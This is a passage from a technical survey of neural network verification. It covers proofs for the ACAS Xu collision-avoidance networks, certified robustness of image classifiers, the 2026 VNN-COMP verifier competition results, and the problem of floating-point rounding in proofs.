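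NP-completeness does not depend on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so the claimed refutation does not affect it. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it remains open whether any NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. OpenAI's algorithm also gives verifiers no practical benefit. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow expects that no version of it will ever beat the search methods in today's 3-SAT solvers.

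### From one advisory to a whole flight

Reluplex's results are open loop, meaning that each covers a single run of a network. Collision avoidance is a closed loop, in which each advisory affects the situation the system faces next. Every second, the system reads the situation, picks one of the 45 networks and issues an advisory. The aircraft then turns, which changes the starting point for the next run. A proof of safety has to cover the whole sequence of runs and the motion of both aircraft.

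Property φ₃ shows how little we may learn from a single run. At the lowest speeds it allows, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second. The usual definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance under 500 feet with no vertical separation. At that speed, two aircraft at the same altitude and 1,800 feet apart are two thirds of a second from a near collision. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft about 12 feet sideways. Reluplex proved that the network does not output "clear of conflict" at this point, which is useful to know, but by then no advisory could help.

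Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove safety for the closed loop. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the system's own aircraft keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Real encounters are harder, but a system should at least be safe under these conditions. An encounter begins when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 11.5 miles) apart, the distance at which the networks start operating. The system's own aircraft may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

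Bak and Tran avoided reasoning about ReLUs by changing the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network. Only finitely many inputs can then occur, and running the network on an input shows what it advises for that input. This works for a network of any size or type, but only if it has few input variables. The rounded system approximates the original, and finer rounding makes the approximation closer.

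They also worked backwards, from the collisions to the start:

1. Divide all the collision states into small cells. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
2. For a given cell and final advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This is possible because the motion is linear while an advisory lasts.
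3. Run the networks on those earlier states and keep only the ones in which the system would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If the chain gets back beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system has a path from a legitimate start to a collision. If every chain dies out first, the rounded system is safe.

When a chain succeeds, the method simulates the original system, without rounding, from the chain's starting point. If this also ends in a collision, the original system is unsafe. If not, the rounding is too coarse, and the search continues with finer steps. Bak and Tran proved that the process always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one.

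It ended with collisions, usually in less than a minute. They traced four in detail.

In one case, the intruder flew at 1,113 feet per second and the system's own aircraft at 140. The system advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still came within 310 feet of each other. Bak and Tran attributed this to the low speed and suggested a longer range. But the slow aircraft flew nearly 8,000 feet after the first advisory, so it had room to avoid the intruder. By the same equations of motion, a steady weak left turn starting at the first advisory would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart.

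In a worse case, the system caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft the system was guiding had already left the intruder's path. The system then kept advising right turns, which brought the aircraft back in front of the intruder.

In the third case, an aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second and the difference in altitude was shrinking. It seems the collision could have been avoided if the system had stopped advising right turns in the last few seconds. The fourth case lasted 159 seconds, and the intruder was fairly slow, at 390 feet per second. At second 142 the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction θ passed from −π to π. Both values mean straight behind, but as inputs to a network they are as far apart as two values of θ can be. Bak and Tran consider this jump the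 likely cause of the collision.

### How much the collisions and the proofs count for

The prototype's earlier evaluation estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000, using encounters that resemble real traffic and include sensor noise. That estimate is compatible with the four collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations under their own assumptions, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 collisions on average, and in nearly all of them the intruder was very fast and the system's own aircraft was slow. With changing vertical separation, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision with one flying at 390.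 Random testing could therefore show that the system was unsafe, but it gave a misleading picture of which encounters were dangerous.

Engineers usually judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them, so rare collisions are tolerable if the system prevents many more. This is reasonable, since no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a crash. But a system can score well on this measure and still steer some aircraft into collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran examined the networks but not the original table, so it is unclear whether compressing the table into networks introduced these faults.

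Proofs of safety did succeed under narrower conditions. The rounded system is safe against every intruder the model allows when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Even the low end of that range, about 680 miles per hour, is faster than airliners cruise. This proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. Another proof succeeded within about a minute with the speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder.

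These theorems hold for the rounded system, so an operator relying on them would have to install the rounding too. Bak and Tran see this as a possible route to approval, with some loss of performance, and point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. The proofs also check for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could close the gap between checks, and there are more general methods for closed loops that do not depend on a small number of inputs.

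Katz and colleagues recognised in 2017 that their properties did not guarantee collision avoidance. They suggested combining Reluplex with work by Jeannin and others, who had analysed a table version of ACAS X to find regions in which no collision can occur. Researchers could then establish safety by working out from the motion of the aircraft which advisories are safe in each situation, and proving that the network never gives any other. The ten properties were reasonable requirements for an adviser, but they were not derived this way and did not cover what happens when an aircraft follows the advice for a minute.

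## Image classifiers: proving that small changes do not alter the answer

The aircraft networks have five inputs, and their designers had a table of advisories to compare them with. Image classifiers have many more inputs and no such table. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a cat. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore concern local robustness, which requires only that small changes to a given picture leave the answer the same.

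### A property that needs no definition of a cat

A classifier f gives each class a score, and its answer is the class with the highest score. For a picture c and a distance ε, local robustness says:

{ |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i }

r ← f(x)

{ the class with the highest score in r is the class with the highest score in f(c) }

This precondition limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The other common choice is to limit the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to many.

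Distances are usually given as fractions of 255 because a digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, each value may go up or down by as much as eight steps, so each of the 3,072 values has up to 17 possibilities. One such proof can therefore cover up to 17^3,072 pictures, a number with 3,780 digits.

Interest in local robustness grew after Christian Szegedy and others discovered adversarial examples in 2013. These are pictures with changes, often too small to notice, that make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences, but most of the heuristic ones later failed against stronger attacks (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A proof of local robustness also rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet. By 2022, local robustness was the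 most discussed property of neural networks, according to Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*).

Convenience probably helped too, because the specification needs only a picture and a distance. A test set of 10,000 pictures supplies 10,000 specifications without an expert having to write them. Choosing the distance still takes some judgement. Meng and colleagues point out that a proof for a negligible distance may not reflect how robust the network is, while a large distance can include pictures that deserve a different answer.

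A useless network can also be locally robust. One that labels every picture "cat" is locally robust around every picture, at any distance. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and proved locally robust. The "cat" network would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes.

### Computing bounds

A verifier proves local robustness by showing that the margin between the score of c's class and each other score stays above zero for all permitted pictures, so the answer cannot change. Exact case splitting on the ReLUs, as in Reluplex, is too slow for most image networks, so verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before.

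The one-input network from the previous section is small enough to do this by hand:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

The property to prove is again g(x) ≤ 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest kind of bound propagation. It bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the minimum of the second from the maximum of the first gives an upper bound of 1 on their difference. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately even though both depend on the same x. No x makes ReLU(x) equal to 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) equal to 0.

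Linear relaxation keeps that connection by working with formulas in x instead of plain numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1. An upper bound on g needs the upper line for ReLU(x) and the lower line for ReLU(x − 0.5), because g subtracts the latter:

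g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it reaches 1.5. The best slope is α = 0.5, which cancels the terms in x and leaves a bound of 0.75, tighter but still above 0.6.

The verifier now has to divide the problem. Branch and bound means splitting a verification problem into cases until each can be proved or refuted from its bounds. Here it is enough to split at x = 0, where ReLU(x) switches on. For x between −1 and 0, both units are off and g is 0. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, so only ReLU(x − 0.5) needs a relaxation. With slope 1 the bound becomes

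g(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

and the property is proved. The verifier never had to decide whether ReLU(x − 0.5) was on or off for positive x. Good bounds save work in this way, since every unit that the verifier can leave undecided halves the number of cases. With intervals alone, the same split would have achieved nothing, because the upper bound for x between 0 and 1 is still 1. Interval arithmetic proves the property only after someone cuts the range into at least five pieces.

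CROWN, a method from 2018, carries linear bounds of this kind through a whole network. Ladner and colleagues describe its successors. α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that each tighten the bound. β-CROWN adds branch and bound. In the example, splitting on ReLU(x) halved the range of x, but in a large network the verifier usually splits on a unit deep inside, and the condition "this unit is on" does not correspond to a simple range of input images. β-CROWN includes such conditions when it calculates the bounds, using a further set of adjustable numbers, β.

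These calculations run well on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. Branch and bound is also complete, because the verifier can keep splitting until every ReLU is fixed. In the worst case, however, it must examine as many cases as plain enumeration.

### Training networks for verification

Even good bounds are often useless on a network with only ordinary training, because the error from each layer's relaxation carries over into the next. Certified training makes the network itself easier to verify.

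Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. For robustness, one would like to reduce the worst loss that any permitted change to the picture can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so researchers use two substitutes:

L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_bound

L_attack is the loss on the worst picture that an automated attack finds, and L_bound is an upper limit on the loss, computed by bound propagation. Training on L_attack produces networks that resist known attacks but come with no guarantee, while training on L_bound makes networks easier to verify but less accurate on unaltered pictures. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest current methods, minimizes a mixture of the two, w·L_bound + (1 − w)·L_attack, where w controls the trade-off. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based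 Certified Training*, note that the methods with the best results compute L_bound by interval arithmetic, which is perhaps surprising given how loose intervals are.

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark, part of the 2026 verification competition, shows the benefits and drawbacks of such training. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and checked each on 10,000 test pictures with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per picture. Two of the rows below use TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger pictures than CIFAR-10.

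| Pictures and L∞ distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
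| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The normal-width network for a distance of 8/255 classifies only 57.19% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for only 35.49%. For about another 20%, the network classifies the picture correctly, but the verifier evidently found a nearby picture with a different answer. Only 1.34% of the checks ran out of time, so a faster verifier would hardly help, and the main weakness at this distance is in the network.

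At 2/255 the verifier matters much more. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, 60.28% against 66.04%, but more than twice as many unfinished checks. If all the pictures with unfinished checks turned out to be robust, the wide network's score would rise to 74.61% and the normal network's to 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust but harder to verify. Its 1,433 unfinished checks took nearly 17 days of computing time.

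Kaulen and colleagues retuned several training methods and compared them over the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 8/255, they found only marginal progress since researchers began training with interval bounds in 2019, but the newer methods bring clear gains at smaller distances. Published scores also tend to be too high, because researchers commonly seem to choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate images, the results were worse in every comparison.

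They also found that long time limits add little. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total checking time for one set of CIFAR-10 networks from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the comparison between methods unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks they can verify quickly instead of raising time limits to verify the answers for a few more pictures.

### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

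ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1,000 classes in its standard version. Classifiers usually take its pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, so each picture has 150,528 colour values. In 2019 no method based on bounding a network's layers worked at this scale. Cohen and colleagues avoided this limitation by using randomized smoothing, which requires no analysis of the network's interior.

Take any classifier f and a picture x. Make many copies of x, add random noise to every colour value of each copy, and let f classify them all. The smoothed classifier, S, returns the class that gets the most votes:

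S(x) = the class that f(x + noise) is most likely to return

The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the winning class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of S stays the same for every picture within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

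Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, a simpler and safe version is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, R is 0.64 when 90% of the votes go to "cat" and 1.16 when 99% do.

The theorem works because the noise is large compared with the change it protects against. Altering the picture by a small amount δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. The worst possible f for a given p_A divides the space of pictures along a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that f, the winning class keeps a share of

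Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ)

where |δ| is the L2 size of the change. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of size 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes with "cat". The share falls to one half when the change reaches R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size or design. But it uses exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower limit for p_A. For each picture, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The result is therefore a statistical guarantee, unlike a proof by branch and bound. Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 3.8 times σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

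The guarantee holds only for S. The original network f may still change its answer after a tiny alteration, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the vote every time. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the procedure declines to answer if the vote is too close. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds and declined to answer for 12% of the pictures. An attacker could cause more refusals by pushing the vote towards a tie, even with a change smaller than R.

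Choosing σ also involves a compromise. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, too little noise gives a weak certificate, and too much loses information about the class. Cohen and colleagues reduced the damage from noise by training f on noisy pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) avoids this special training by using a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures, to clean each copy before an off-the-shelf classifier classifies it. This gave the best certified L2 robustness of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

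Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that sampling requires. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the thousands of noisy runs with a single run and an approximate formula for how noise affects the scores. This makes certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue theoretically that the certificates remain valid, but their method samples from an approximation of the network, whereas Cohen and colleagues sampled the network itself.

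Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, obtain deterministic guarantees on ImageNet by building networks from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. Suppose such a network decides between two classes by the sign of a single output. If that output is 0.3, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can bring it to zero and alter the answer. The certificate requires only one run of the network and no sampling. The largest of these networks has 2 billion parameters.

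| Work | Guarantee | L2 radius | Standard accuracy on ImageNet | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | statistical | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | statistical | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | deterministic | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | deterministic | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, Hu and colleagues improved on the 14.2% certified accuracy of an earlier deterministic method, but smoothing had reached 37% seven years before. Making the network larger seems to help. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of the network's layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

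### What a pixel distance leaves out

An L2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel or 8 steps to a thousand pixels, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If the change is spread over a whole ImageNet picture, the radius allows less than one step per colour value. Brightening the entire picture by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, is a change of size 1.52. A certificate of radius 1 therefore does not cover it, although the network would very probably give the same answer.

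L∞ distances work better for changes in brightness but poorly for movement. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by up to 255 steps, far more than the 8 steps that are already difficult to certify with current methods. Small rotations have the same effect, and snow or fog can change most of the picture by large amounts. A person would still recognise the cat in all these cases, so the distance between two pictures is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing.

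Objects outside the classifier's classes raise a different problem. A CIFAR-10 classifier must assign every picture to one of ten classes, none of which is "giraffe". It may label a giraffe as a horse, and a verifier may well prove that this label is locally robust, since local robustness does not require the label to be correct.

The approach does not have to use pixel distances. Meng and colleagues mention weather, blur and sensor noise as other sources of altered inputs, and hold that in a formal analysis these do not differ from adversarial examples. Logically that is correct, because a specification can describe any set of pictures that someone can define. For brightness, one can write x = c + b, where the same unknown b is added to every colour value, and ask for a proof for all b between −0.2 and 0.2. This covers much larger changes than 8/255 and leaves the verifier with one unknown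 instead of 3,072. The verifier can then split the range of b into small pieces, much as it split the range of x for g.

Some of the competition's benchmarks already include changes of this kind. In MetaRoom, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a network recognises 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves forward or turns. The permitted movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. To fit the competition's format, the designers replaced the set of camera views with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. These limits allow every real view but also many pictures that no camera position could produce, so the verifier has to prove more than the application requires. Another benchmark uses a trained network to generate sheared (slanted) handwritten digits.

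Smoothing can also be adapted by adding the noise to, for example, the angle of a rotation instead of the pixels. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is a recent paper in a line of work on certifying robustness to image transformations.

Each of these methods requires the change to be described mathematically first. That is easy for brightness and possible for rotation and camera movement. Snow is much harder, because a formula or simulation may leave out the features of real snow that cause the network to make mistakes, and the proof would then hold only for the modeled snow. These specifications cover only permitted changes to known pictures, so they exclude a giraffe, which is not an altered version of any picture in the test set.

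## The 2026 verification competition: which domains the tools reach and how far to trust them

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that supplied several benchmarks in the last two sections, is the closest thing the field has to a regular measure of its progress. In 2026 its organisers ran thirteen verifiers on 3,618 problems, grouped into 30 benchmarks. In 2025, seven verifiers completed an evaluation on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won both years.

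### Rules and results

Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. A wrong answer costs 150 points, so one error cancels fifteen successes. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The participating teams vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, which in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. These are the main-track results for nine of the tools, from the report by Ladner and colleagues:

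| Tool | Problems settled | Share | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 46% | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 41% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 17% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 8% | 955 |

The winner's 94% overstates what verifiers can do with networks in general, because benchmark proposers choose networks and time limits that the tools have some hope of handling. One benchmark uses vision transformers, a type of image network related to language models. Its proposers removed most of the layers and replaced one standard component, which left networks with about 70,000 parameters that classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Another benchmark uses an object detector whose main part was replaced with a much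 smaller network. The database benchmark was originally a tree of networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs second. Verifiers cannot easily handle that choice, so its proposers trained one larger network instead. α,β-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks, including these three.

One sentence-classification benchmark with very small networks also supplies almost a third of the problems. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91%.

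Some proposers make their benchmarks harder on purpose. For CIFAR-100, an image dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, they removed the images that simple bound propagation could already verify. The certified-training benchmark includes problems on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the benchmark's 60 problems.

SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, gives some idea of how much of the competition is easy. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation, without splitting the problem into cases. It still settled 46% of the main track, including 149 of the 150 malware problems. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

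### Domains, sizes and properties

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results in nine application areas.

| Application | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about turn advisories | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to selected pixels | 18 | 0 | 18 |
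| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Power grids | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted settings violate grid limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Malware | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | No description published | 121 | 29 | 150 |
| Database indexes and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Limited prediction error; larger output for larger input | 194 | 0 | 194 |
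| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | Same class throughout a region containing rewordings | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Predicted lifetime is stable, moves in the right direction and stays in range | 45 | 17 | 62 |

The applications vary widely, but in most of them the tools check that a number stays within limits or a label stays the same when the input changes a little. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are nearly all restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign problems, and the other nine are open.

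The ImageNet network, VGG-16, has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. One reason is that the six-hour limit allows an average of 20 minutes for each property. Another is that some of the properties cover changes to only one randomly chosen pixel, though others cover more, up to the whole picture. A small change to one pixel probably leaves almost every ReLU firmly on or off, so the verifier has few units to split on. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 problems on networks that generate pictures of a road and have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

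The permitted changes can also be extremely small, like the camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre in MetaRoom. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of that benchmark's 100 properties and found counterexamples to six, though some of these may be images that no camera could take. A robot crossing a room almost immediately leaves the region any of these proofs covers.

### Wrong answers

Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 wrong or unsupported answers. The tool is an early version written by one unaffiliated developer, David Shriver, who blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Many of Agate's answers may therefore have been right but lacked valid evidence.

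NeuralSAT, a more established tool, made 86 of its 94 errors on the sentence benchmark. The penalties reduced its score there to zero, although it answered 963 of the 1,080 problems correctly. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86, it would have finished third overall instead of fourth.

Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch such errors. SAT ReLU translates logic puzzles into networks, much as Sälzer and Lange did in their hardness proof, so its designer knows in advance which properties hold. SuperSimple made 14 errors on it, and another tool, CORA, made one. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples in places where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT made eight of its errors on this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, made its only error there.

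On most other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every tool that answered "proved" gets full points, whether or not it had a proof. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proved properties, 115 of them for ACAS Xu.

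The gap may also have affected the vision transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of those problems, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. The results don't show whether ACT has a better method for this type of network or whether some of its proofs are wrong. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and the proposers of this one warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers because they removed most pictures with known counterexamples.

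### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck came second, with 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Bak is one of the competition's organisers and co-wrote the study that found collisions in the ACAS Xu system. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including bound propagation and exact solvers, but its developers call its branch-and-bound method for graphics processors "maybe new". Their group's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 errors.

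Vibecheck's answers depend on the verifier's own code being correct because, unlike the machine-written software proofs of 2026, they did not go through a small proof checker. The same is true of its hand-written competitors. A clean record on a few thousand test problems is good evidence that a verifier is correct, but does not prove it.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about an idealised network. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. ONNX, the file format for networks in the competition, does not specify the order, so two computers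 can get different outputs from the same file.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, x = 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A valid proof over the real numbers that SoftSign never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program.

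Such differences are usually tiny, and they matter most close to the boundary of a property. When Manino and colleagues converted older competition problems into C programs, the known counterexamples still worked for all but two of 208 violated properties. But an attacker can look for the exceptions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites one group that searched for floating-point counterexamples to properties already proved over the real numbers, and another that built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

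The competition changed its rules on counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against tools that reported a proof.

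Contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. In a 50-problem benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so the tools must have given opposite answers to at least one problem.

### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To make the answer "proved" checkable too, the verifier has to record why no counterexample exists. For example, the earlier sections used the network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the property g(x) ≤ 0.6. When the first unit is on and the second is off, the output equals x, and x is at most 0.5. A counterexample in this case would need x > 0.6, so the record could show that the two inequalities together imply 0.6 < 0.5, which is impossible.

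Larger cases involve many inequalities, and the verifier has to multiply each by a suitable number so that they add up to a contradiction. Finding the cases and multipliers is the hard part. Once the verifier has written them down, a simple program can check that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction.

Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, produces proofs of this kind. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it is also subject to rounding errors. A second checker, written in the Imandra language, uses exact arithmetic but is slower. The competition does not yet require such proofs. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal. They also plan to explore using known answers for scoring on benchmarks where those answers exist.

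### Classical verifiers on network code

Another way to deal with rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Several classical verifiers can analyse floating-point arithmetic in C programs, so Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs with known answers. They range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

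On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% wrongly, and left the rest unsettled. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all of them false alarms. Pinaka had 115 correct and 82 wrong. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help develop, had 162 correct and none wrong. Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose code is in C's math library and was not included in the programs. Supplying that code removed most of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors but only slightly increased the number of correct answers.

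Network size is the greater obstacle. The collection includes logic puzzles translated into networks, and ESBMC solved only those with five variables and a few with eight. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 problems in a similar benchmark, which had up to 100 variables. The comparison is rough because the problems and hardware differ, but the gap is very large. Of 296 problems about small control networks from an earlier competition, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven verifiers solved none. Users must currently choose between verifiers that handle large networks but ignore rounding and verifiers that model rounding but handle only very small networks.

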